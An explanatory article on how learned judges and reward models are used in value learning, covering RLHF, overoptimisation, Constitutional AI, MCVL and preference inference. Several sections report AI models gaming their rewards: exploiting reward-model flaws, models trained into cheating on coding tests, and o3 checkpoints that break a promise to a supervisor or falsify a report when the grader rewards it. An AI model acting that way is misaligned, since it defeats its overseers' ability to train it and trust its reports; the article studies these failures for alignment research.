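# Learned judgment models in structured designs for learning human values

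## What a learned judge does and what explicit structure adds

Value learning is the task of getting an AI system to learn what people want or value from data, behaviour or feedback. It exists because nobody has managed to write human values down completely enough for a machine to act on them. Many approaches use a learned judgment model, or judge, which is a trained neural network that predicts how people would evaluate an action, an outcome or a statement, or what goal they have. Designers surround the judge with some amount of explicit structure, meaning the parts of the system they wrote down, such as rules, a probability model, a voting procedure, a planner or a definition. Two systems with the same judge can behave very differently because their designers use it for different tasks.

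### Three designs for one decision

Suppose a household assistant is tidying a study while its owner is out. It finds a drawer of old letters and has to decide whether to throw them away. Its designers have trained a judge on a large collection of household actions and people's ratings of them.

The simplest design has the assistant take whichever action the judge scores highest. The judge is then the target, meaning that designers train or select the system to maximise the judge's output. Reward models, the networks whose scores developers use to train chatbots, are targets in this sense. Suppose the people who supplied the ratings mostly approved of clearing out old paper. "Throw away the old letters" then gets a high score, and the assistant throws them away even though they came from the owner's late mother. A wider search can make this worse. An assistant that compares ten thousand possible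 actions will tend to choose one that the judge overrates, since a large overestimate is one way for an action to come first. Overoptimisation means pushing a judge's score so high that the true value it stood for levels off or falls.

A more careful designer might use the judge only to estimate the probability *p* that the owner would approve of discarding the letters, and write the rest of the decision by hand. Suppose the designer counts a cleared drawer as a gain of 1 and the destruction of letters the owner wanted as a loss of 20. Discarding then has an expected value of *p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 21*p* − 20, which is positive only when *p* exceeds about 0.95. The rule is cautious, and anyone can read it and dispute the 20. But if the judge outputs 0.98 where a well-informed estimate would be 0.6, the rule returns +0.58 instead of the correct −7.4, and the assistant throws the letters out.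 The judge is a component of this design because its output enters the calculation that determines the decision.

The judge can also be limited to proposing what to look at. The designers then need a separate model of the owner's wishes. The LessWrong wiki entry *Value Learning* describes one method, which Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011. An agent holds a pool of possible utility functions (numerical descriptions of what someone wants), gives each a probability based on what it has observed, and chooses the action with the highest expected value across the pool. Suppose the pool for the letters has two entries. With probability 0.7 the owner wants a clear study and has forgotten the letters, and with probability 0.3 the owner treasures them. The gain is still 1 and the loss is still 20, and interrupting the owner with a phone call subtracts 0.2.

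| Action | If the owner wants a clear study (0.7) | If the owner treasures the letters (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the letters | 1 | −20 | −5.3 |
| Leave them in the drawer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone first, then act on the reply | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

A real list of actions would be far longer and each evaluation would take time, so the judge picks which actions the model evaluates first. If it picks only "discard" and "leave", the assistant leaves the letters alone, which is slightly worse than phoning. With more time, the assistant would reach the phone call further down the list and prefer it. The judge in this design is a heuristic. It guides the search for an answer, and the model of the owner's wishes determines which answer is right.

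### Would unlimited computing remove the judge's errors?

Component and heuristic are easy to confuse because in both, a network's guess goes into an explicit procedure and an action comes out. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the effect of the judge's errors would disappear if the explicit part of the system had unlimited computing, with the same data and the same judge. For the list of suggestions it would, because the model would eventually consider every action. For the probability of 0.98 it would not, because the formula needs just one multiplication and one subtraction, and a faster computer would return the same +0.58. A better judge or a different formula would help. For the target, the effect would also remain, and extra computing can do harm by allowing a wider search through the judge's mistakes.

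In applying this test, designers can miss that extra computing corrects a bad suggestion only if the search eventually reaches the options the judge ranked low. Suppose the assistant deletes every action below some score before the model of the owner's wishes runs. If "phone first" is among the deleted actions, further evaluation cannot recover it, and the judge has become a component in that part of the decision, even if the design document calls it something else.

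We can also infer little from the test about an assistant with five seconds to decide, because a heuristic's errors affect real decisions whenever time runs out before the search is finished. Some designs skip the explicit step on purpose. *Neurosymbolic Value-Inspired AI* (Sheth and Roy, 2023) proposes an architecture in which neural networks make fast, routine decisions, an explicit representation of shared values supports slow deliberation, and a further layer chooses which of the two to run. In the paper's driving example, the fast part makes most decisions. An unchecked guess can still be a heuristic if the slow procedure defines the right answer and could have corrected the guess, but nobody finds out at the time whether the guess was wrong.

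Unlimited computing does not fix errors in the explicit part either. These separate errors, called misspecification, are mistakes in what the designers wrote down, such as a wrong assumption about how people choose. If the designers had set the probability that the owner treasures the letters at one in a thousand, the model would value discarding them at about 0.98 and phoning at about 0.80. A complete search would then discard the letters, whether it used a perfect judge or no judge.

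### AlphaZero, where the rules settle who won

Board games provide a working example of networks used as heuristics, which people in AI alignment have borrowed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

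AlphaZero has one neural network with two outputs. Given a board position, it returns a probability for each possible move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of how the game will end. On their own these are guesses. To choose a move, the program simulates many continuations from the current position, building a tree. At each branching it favours moves with a high probability, a high average value in the positions that follow, and few visits so far. It then picks its move based on how often the simulations visited each one. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the move probabilities control the breadth of the tree, because the program spends little time on unpromising moves, and the value estimate controls its depth, because the program can estimate how good a line is without playing it to the end.

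The rules come in at the end of the game. They score the final position as a loss (−1), a draw (0) or a win (+1), and this outcome, *z*, is what the program trains *v* to predict. It trains **p** to match the distribution of moves that the search arrived at, **π**. The quantity that training minimises is

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

where the first term penalises wrong forecasts of the outcome, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the result of the search, and the last keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. So the network learns from a score that it cannot influence except by playing better.

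Good guesses greatly reduce the amount of search needed. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, then a champion chess program, and lost none of their 100 games at a minute a move. Its strength also rose faster with thinking time than Stockfish's did. That fits the idea that search corrects the network's mistakes, though the measurements cover only short thinking times. The claim about unlimited computing is an argument from how the algorithm works. The algorithm's preference for rarely visited moves makes it return to neglected ones, and Silver and colleagues added noise to the move probabilities to make it explore. A search that went on long enough would follow every line to a finished game, where the rules give the score and *v* is unnecessary.

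Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor of AlphaZero, as a model for building safe systems. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he proposed replacing the tree search with another way of spending more thought on a question, such as having a system call on itself many times to break the question into pieces, and then training the system to predict the result directly. This appealed to him partly because nobody knows where to get a reward function that faithfully tracks what people care about. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, objected that the tree search works because somebody eventually wins the game, which keeps the move probabilities from drifting away from reality. Even two players who move at random produce a winner, which gives the system a signal to learn from. Christiano accepted that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense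 "better-grounded" than his general scheme.

The comparison is weakest here because no rule settles what people value. The letters do not reach a final position that anyone can score, and watching the owner's behaviour is not enough on its own, because many different sets of wishes would produce the same behaviour. Kaj Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* opens with the complaint that value-learning systems have no satisfactory definition of human values to learn. Collecting more labels may not fill this gap. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) points out that verdicts on the same action differ between people, times and contexts, and concludes that clearly labelled ground truth for moral behaviour is often impossible to obtain.

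A design for value learning therefore has to supply its own standard for which answers count as right. The standard might be a set of written principles, the outcome of a vote, or a probability model of what one person wants. Somebody has to choose it and may choose badly, whereas the rules of Go cannot be wrong about who won, because they define winning. AlphaZero has the further advantage that its training data came from the rules, so the standard did not share the network's errors. A judge of household actions learns from human ratings, and the designers may well have used the same ratings to write their model of the owner's wishes. If the raters were careless about other people's letters, the judge will rank "discard" first and the model will rate it as acceptable.

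### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

Machine ethics studies how to build moral considerations into machines. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial Morality*, divided approaches into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. A top-down approach turns existing principles into an algorithm; *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) gives Kant's categorical imperative as an example. A bottom-up approach has the machine learn from labelled examples or by trial and error, and a hybrid combines written principles with learning. According to the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), top-down work assumes that people already know enough about ethics and need only translate it into an algorithm, while bottom-up work assumes a large enough supply of correctly labelled data. But deciding which labels are correct requires an ethical standard, and that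 standard is missing. The categories are still used, for instance in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026).

Tennant and colleagues turned the three boxes into a continuum from hard-coded rules to fully learned morality. They put training on human feedback, which uses people's rankings of a model's outputs as the training signal, at the learned end. They put a supervisor written in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, near the rule end. It rules out forbidden actions before a learning agent chooses among the rest. They found most existing work at the two extremes and argued for the middle. Rules are easy to oversee, but they contradict one another and miss what people never put into words. Learning picks up unspoken preferences, but it offers no guarantees and can produce an agent that exploits flaws in its reward. Tennant argued again in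 a January 2026 talk, *Between Rules and Reasoning*, that neither extreme has succeeded on its own.

That may well be right, but a position on the continuum describes how much of a system is learned, not what the learned part does. Two hybrids show the difference. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) wrote ethical principles in formal logic and derived from them "test propositions" for any planned action. The action is ethical only if its test propositions are true, and learned models may judge whether they are. They wanted to keep values out of the learned part because, they argued, data about how people behave cannot show how people ought to behave. They cited Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from Twitter users. For the letters, a principle of respect for the owner's plans might yield the proposition "the owner has no further use for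 these letters". If the judge wrongly rates this as true, the verdict will be wrong, and further logic cannot correct it. Kim and colleagues confined the judge to questions of fact, but it is still a component on which the verdict depends.

Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, is the other hybrid. As Tennant and colleagues describe it, language models read written principles and pick the response that fits them better, their choices train a reward model, and the developers then train a chatbot to score well with that reward model. The method uses learned judgment in two places. The language model's reading of a principle is a component in producing the labels, since it decides which response counts as better, and the reward model is a target for the chatbot's training. The principles are explicit, but they affect the last stage only through what the reward model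 learned. A follow-up by Tennant et al., *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, proposes combining learned reward models with moral rewards that the designers define in advance, so that only part of the target is learned.

A single network can also serve several functions at once. The household assistant's designers could use one large language model to list the possible actions, estimate the probability that the owner would approve of each, and grade the assistant's conduct during training. The model would then be a heuristic, a component and a target respectively, and the test has to be applied separately to each use of its output. A longer search would repair an incomplete list of actions, but it would not correct a mistaken probability. The grades could not be relied on to expose that mistake, because they come from the same network.

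## Reward models: the learned judge as the training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a chatbot on people's judgments, and it makes a learned judge the training target. Developers use it for tasks where nobody knows how to write down a reward. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. No fact settles which poem is better, but most people can say which one they like more, and RLHF starts from such choices.

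### From paired comparisons to a score

A language model writes two answers to each prompt in a set, and raters choose the one they prefer. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, to these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher numbers.

Raters supply choices while the reward model produces numbers, so the fitting stage needs an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the assumed probability that a rater picks A is

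*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%, and scores of 4 and 1 give 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Developers fit the network by minimising

loss = −Σ log *P*(chosen answer over rejected answer)

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the rater picked the answer that scored 2, the comparison adds about 0.31 to the loss. If the rater picked the answer that scored 1, it adds 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order.

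In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most developers also charge a price for moving away from the starting model. They maximise

E[*r*(*y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy (the distribution of answers the model gives), π₀ is the policy it started with, KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and β sets the price. A simpler method, best-of-*n* sampling, skips this training. The language model writes *n* answers and the system returns the one with the highest score.

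### The assumed model of how people choose

Even this design contains explicit structure, because designers wrote down the Bradley-Terry formula, which can be wrong about people. It rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also gives the same result whether every rater picks A 73% of the time or 73% of raters always pick A. The fitting treats each label as independent, although Lambert points out that people's preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row.

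When raters compare sequences of actions, designers must also decide what to assume the raters are adding up. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose the goal is six moves away. Path A goes three moves the wrong way to fetch a coin, and path B goes three moves toward the goal.

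The most common assumption is that people compare the reward collected along each path. Path A then wins by −2 to −3, and the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose it. An alternative assumption is that people compare regret, the amount each path loses relative to the best possible play. Path B loses nothing, while Path A loses 5 points overall because it ends nine moves from the goal. This model therefore predicts that 99% will choose B. If people actually compare regret but the algorithm assumes summed reward, it may infer from their choices that coins are bad.

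Knox and others had found that regret describes people's choices better than summed reward does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could bring people's choices closer to whichever model the algorithm assumes. Subjects first learned the game's rewards by driving the vehicle themselves. In one experiment, with around 40 people per group, the screen displayed either the summed reward or the regret of each path, and choices moved towards the model that uses the displayed quantity (p < 0.01 in both cases). Teaching people to calculate the quantity also worked, with 10 people per group.

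Rewording the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards summed reward more than asking "Which path do you prefer?" (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift towards regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, a question meant to favour one model moved choices significantly towards a different one.

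Data that fitted the assumed model better usually produced better reward functions. The exception was the group trained to calculate summed reward. Their choices matched the model closely, but the algorithm learned a worse reward function from them than from the untrained group's choices.

These are small studies of a toy task. The distinction does not arise in most chatbot training, because raters compare single answers, but it would matter for agents that take many steps. A harder problem is checking whether a new question improves the result. The researchers could do this because they had taught participants the true rewards, but nobody has the true rewards for a person's values. A developer who rewords a question and gets tidier data cannot easily tell whether people are expressing the same values more clearly or answering something else.

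### Why a nearly perfect judge picks bad answers

Suppose people do choose as the formula assumes, and the fitted judge is right about 999 of every 1,000 answers. The remaining answer exploits a flaw in the judge, perhaps by sounding confident about something false, and scores higher than any honest answer. A single random answer has a 0.1% chance of being an exploit. But a system that generates 1,000 independent answers and returns the top-scored one will return an exploit whenever the batch contains at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

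| Answers generated | Chance of returning an exploit if 1 in 1,000 answers is one | Chance if 1 in 10,000 is one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A judge with a tenth of the errors helps, but a developer who then searches ten times as widely is back at 63%.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect without generating a batch. The policy that best balances score against the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(*y*)e^(*r*(*y*)/β). Suppose exploits start as 1 answer in 1,000 and score 2 points more than ordinary answers, which all score the same. Exploits then make up about 5% of the output at β = 0.5 and nearly all of it at β = 0.1.

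Developers could easily miss such a flaw, because they often test a reward model by its average error on answers from the starting model. If that average is ε and all of the error falls on a fraction δ of the answers, the average error on those answers is ε/δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the judge looks excellent on average but overrates the exploits by 10 points. Optimisation shifts the language model towards these exploits, so the average error on its answers approaches 10. A low average error on the starting model's answers limits the error after optimisation only if something also limits the shift. If no answer becomes more than *C* times as likely as it was, the new average error is at most *C*ε.

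In 2022, Skalse and colleagues proved a related result about reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward but lowers the intended one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) summarises the result as showing that designers cannot rule out reward hacking unless they restrict the possible policies or control the optimisation.

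The best-known early measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a "gold" reward model stand in for people, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimised answers against the proxies. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. The gold score rises until *d* = *a*/2*b* and then falls. At *d* = *a*/*b* the whole gain has gone. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the gold score. A larger language model did not solve the problem: it gave better answers overall and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

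In a LessWrong summary of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the team added that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL distance. In their setting, the penalty limited how far training moved along the curve of gold score against KL distance but did not change the curve. The gold judge was also a network, so the experiment measured how one network departs from another and could not show where either departs from people's values. Lambert describes a similar pattern in ordinary RLHF runs, where the training reward keeps climbing after outside evaluations have peaked and begun to decline.

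*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons (*M*). A curve based on √(log *M*) fitted well across proxy sizes, levels of label noise and optimisation methods. As *M* grows 500-fold over this range, √(log *M*) grows only 1.4-fold, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind seems to change the outcome slowly.

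### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

In the example above, the language model drifts towards answers that happen to exploit one flaw. Training could also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Such a model would be hard to spot because it would behave well whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested for it by changing what models had learned about their grader.

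The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had a language model write thousands of fictional memos, articles and manuals. In one set, an automated OpenAI grader prefers some feature of computer code and another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other set the preferences are swapped. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set, gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often the feature appeared. If *R* is that rate, the measure is

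logit *R*(grader wants it, other authority does not) − logit *R*(other authority wants it, grader does not)

where logit *R* is log(*R*/(1 − *R*)). A positive result means that the model follows the grader. Setting the grader against someone else is essential. A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style might adopt it on the reasonable guess that users like it too.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right authority in nearly every test. It worked less well for the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations, possibly because the original model already did.

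They then tested four checkpoints from a single capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was set against. Preferences changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The conflicts were over matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so the task itself favoured neither side.

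In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in log-odds is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The 87% was also close to the late checkpoint's rate before it received any of the documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

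The measure also rose in models whose training by Redwood Research, a safety research group, had led them to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

This is good evidence that the tendency grew in that run, but it is a single run, and the researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. "Grader" here means any automated scorer, including a program that runs unit tests, so the results do not show that learned reward models in particular cause reward-seeking. If they do, a more accurate judge would not be enough to stop it. The late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader, and a model like that could behave differently wherever it had reason to think no grader was present.

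### Separate scores and readable rubrics

Some researchers avoid a fixed target by using assistance games, for instance, where the system acts while still uncertain about a person's goal. Others keep the reward model but add more explicit structure, for example by splitting its score into parts. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for systems that read both images and text, with separate outputs, or heads, for helpfulness, harmlessness and a weighted total.

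GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied the labels. It rated each answer's helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2 and chose weights to suit the question. An answer rated 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness gets a total of 2 when only helpfulness counts, and 0 when the weights are equal. The reward model learns from both comparisons and ratings by minimising

(1 − λ) × (Bradley-Terry loss on the total) + λ × (squared error of all three outputs)

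with λ setting the balance. On pairs whose labels differed by at least 2 points, a reward model with one output agreed with the labels 79.1% of the time. Training the separate scores first, freezing them and then learning to combine them gave 85.5%. Training all the heads together gave 96.3%, plausibly because what the network learned for one score helped with the others.

The full method, which also retrains the part of the model that processes images, lowered the success rate of attacks on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 48.75% to 31.66% on one benchmark. On another, where harmless-looking text and images are dangerous in combination, the share of safe answers rose from 38.78% to 63.47%.

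Those gains are useful, but they are weaker evidence about human values than the accuracy figures suggest. GPT-4o both wrote the labels and judged the benchmark results, and the 96.3% comes from the team's own validation set. The paper includes a mathematical argument that joint training lowers expected error, but expected error is an average, which can hide a rare exploit. The language model still trains against one learned number, the weighted total. Wen and colleagues did replace 10% of the rejected answers in their comparison data with formulaic ones that had exploited a single-output reward model, which should help against exploits someone has already found.

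Another repair is to find out what a reward model has learned before training anything on it. At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method called ARGO that fits a written rubric to an existing reward model. A language model proposes rubrics, and a second one uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers. ARGO searches for the rubric that minimises

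E[KL(*P*(reward model prefers *y*₁ over *y*₂), *P*(rubric grader prefers *y*₁ over *y*₂))]

Reinforcement learning makes the proposer more likely to write rubrics that agree with the reward model, and the proposer's next prompt includes notes on earlier attempts.

The team tried this on reward models trained on the preferences of two groups. For people resembling ordinary ChatGPT users, the rubric favoured confident answers that accept the user's premise, and concrete output even with minor inaccuracies. For experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, it put more weight on accuracy and following instructions. A reward model for web pages gave more weight to appearance than function, and scored one page with broken buttons higher than its alternative. Developers would want to know about these preferences before training a chatbot on the scores.

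A readable rubric can still be an incomplete description. Rubrics fitted to the first group's reward model reached about 76% accuracy on new comparisons, against 64% for rubrics fitted directly to people's choices. Even the more accurate rubrics were wrong on about a quarter of the comparisons, and a rare exploit could be among them. Sodhi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether deleting a bad criterion from the rubric and training on the edited version would reliably remove the behaviour. If developers trained on it, the language model that applies the rubric would become the new learned judge, with its own flaws to exploit.

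### Fixed rewards and a check on each update

Designers can also write part of the reward themselves, as Tennant et al. propose. They argue that fixed moral rewards are transparent and require few resources but are too simple to adapt to different users, while learned reward models adapt better but make their values harder to see. Their position paper reports no measurements, so it leaves open how to balance the fixed and learned parts.

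The household assistant shows why that balance matters. Suppose its designers subtract 5 points whenever it destroys someone's belongings without permission, but the learned part of the reward overrates throwing out the letters by 10 points. The assistant would still throw them out. A penalty of 50 would prevent this, provided that the system recognises the action as destruction. For unusual cases, designers may need a learned classifier, like those that steer some agents away from immoral actions, and the classifier's mistakes would then affect the supposedly fixed part of the reward.

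Opryshko and colleagues leave the reward alone and check what an agent is about to learn from it. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), works on transitions, each of which records a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. When a new transition arrives, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the transition in its memory and one without. It then estimates how well each copy would do:

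*Ĝ* = Σ γᵗ*R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + γⁿ*Q*(*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ)

The sum adds the rewards that a learned reward model predicts for steps 0 to *n* − 1. The last term is a learned estimate of the rewards from step *n* onward, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The estimator stays frozen during the comparison. The agent keeps the transition only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other copy. To save time, the program runs this check only when the observed reward differs noticeably from the predicted one.

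In one test, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points, which the agent can collect repeatedly by pushing the box down. An ordinary learner collects the points. MCVL's estimator was first trained in a version without the fault, so it gives a lower score to the copy that learned from the faulty cell, and the agent discards the experience. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The checks made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

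MCVL also guarantees that if the estimator is within ε of the true value for both copies, accepting a transition can leave the agent at most 2ε worse off than rejecting it. The guarantee covers each decision separately, so small losses could add up over many decisions. It also assumes that the estimator is accurate about a copy that has just learned to cheat, which is where a learned judge is most likely to be wrong.

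MCVL depends heavily on clean data at the start. Without initial training in a fault-free version of the box task, it did no better than the ordinary learner, but 300 steps of such training were enough for it to succeed in every run. An agent using a frozen reward model fitted to clean data, with no further checks, matched the true-reward agent in five of the seven tasks. The checks helped where that reward model had errors, but they would not help if the estimator already assigned high value to the wrong behavior. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course.

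### How one developer combines them

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how a company combines checks, rubrics and reward models when training a large language model. Reflection uses programs to verify results where possible. For instructions such as a word limit, an answer earns a reward only if it passes a Python check and a language model also finds that it addresses the request. When Reflection used the Python check alone, the model learned to avoid the actual task. For office work, one judge applies a detailed rubric and another assesses whether the finished document achieves its purpose. When they disagree, Reflection looks for a flaw in the task or the rubric.

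For factual questions, a correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0.5 and a wrong answer earns 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model has more than an even chance of being right. This rule replaced a five-level one that also rewarded well-placed confidence. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the language model learned to exploit this.

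Open-ended conversation has no such rule, so Reflection uses a generative reward model, a language model that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer on nine qualities such as clarity and tone. Every two weeks, people rate new answers to 200–300 prompts, and Reflection uses the ratings to recalibrate its judges. Reflection calls these ratings its main defence against overoptimisation.

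The defence was necessary because, in Reflection's first attempt, conversational quality peaked early and then collapsed as the language model exploited the reward model. In a second attempt, with stronger judges and better reference answers, quality levelled off early. The final version added penalties for tricks such as needless follow-up questions, and subtracted points for length because the reward model favoured long answers. Quality then rose throughout training. Reflection's automated comparison predicted that people would prefer Beam to a rival model, GLM 5.2, 56.5% of the time, and people preferred it 56.3% of the time.

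That is a close match, but it is a single comparison on the kind of conversation the judges were calibrated for. Reflection could penalise the follow-up questions only once they had been noticed, and a trick that also fooled raters would not show up in their ratings. Raters' preferences also changed. Early on, they depended most on whether an answer covered everything in the request. As the model improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more, so a reward model fitted to the early ratings would have kept pushing for coverage after raters had started to care more about focus.

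## Defining values before approximating them: Armstrong and Ku

Fresh ratings can keep a judge up to date with what people choose, but a record of choices doesn't show which ones were mistakes. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and June Ku, who came to AI from philosophy and programming, both argued that designers need to define a person's values before they can sensibly approximate them. Their proposals state the definition explicitly and use learned models to estimate what it implies.

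### Three explanations of the same lunch

Suppose a customer picks cake over salad whenever a canteen offers both. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe such a person with two functions. The reward function *R* gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person values it. The planner *p* turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's good sense, habits and biases. Together they produce the policy π, which lists what the person does in each situation:

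*p*(*R*) = π

An observer can see π at most, and wants to recover *R*. At least three pairs fit the customer.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner | What a machine should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Cake |
| Anti-rational cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Salad |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Picks cake whatever the rewards are | Either |

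A fourth, more familiar explanation is that the customer gives later effects less weight. Cake gives the customer 0.3 points of pleasure now and takes away 0.5 points of health later, while salad scores 0. A customer who counts later effects at half their size values the cake at 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 and chooses it, although its full value is −0.2.

Watching the customer in other situations does not show which explanation is right. Suppose the customer says every afternoon, "I should have had the salad." Speaking is another action, so each explanation can account for it. The cake-lover also likes saying this, and the cake-hater hates saying it and therefore says it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the person's entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy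 from that reward function. The proof is one line long because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, already knew of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless: doubling every reward, for example, does not change which behaviour is best. Watching an optimal agent in enough environments resolves others. The ambiguity discussed here remains because the observer does not know how rational the person is.

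If the rewards for cake and salad could be anything from −1 to 1, a machine that wrongly guesses cake and always serves it could lose 2 points. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that no strategy can guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible loss.

Developers of reward models get around the problem by assuming that raters usually pick what they value more. The comparisons alone cannot show that a high score is good, because the Bradley-Terry formula would predict exactly the same choices if every score were multiplied by −1 and raters were assumed to favour lower scores. The developers' assumption is reasonable for two poems about a goldfish but less so for cake.

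### Does the simplest explanation win?

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Their argument has three steps.

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also yields the policy, because a short instruction applies the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
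2. Given the policy, a few more instructions build each pair in the table. For the cake-lover, they assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and then pick the highest reward.
3. The three pairs are therefore within a small constant *c* of the shortest possible length. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in any other pair also changes its length by at most *c*.

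These results hold for any programming language in which the basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting running time as well as length would not help.

They need one more premise to conclude that Occam's razor picks a bad explanation. They conjecture that the pair most people would find reasonable is well above the minimum length, because it must contain so much detail. For example, people shown an irrelevant number will let it influence what they pay, a bias called anchoring, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of someone's values would have to specify the size of every such mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and centuries of work on rationality have not produced a simple procedure for deciding.

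The exact argument is that an observer who knows only the policy, allows any planner, and prefers shorter explanations will choose a degenerate explanation over the reasonable one if the reasonable one is much longer than the shortest.

Critics have attacked that last condition. Under the usual weighting, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's prior probability, so even a 20-bit difference makes it about a million times less likely. If the reasonable pair were the shortest way to generate the behaviour, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to contain it, and Occam's razor would favour the reasonable pair. Physicists could also invent perverse combinations of laws and starting conditions that fit every observation, yet preferring simpler theories works well for them.

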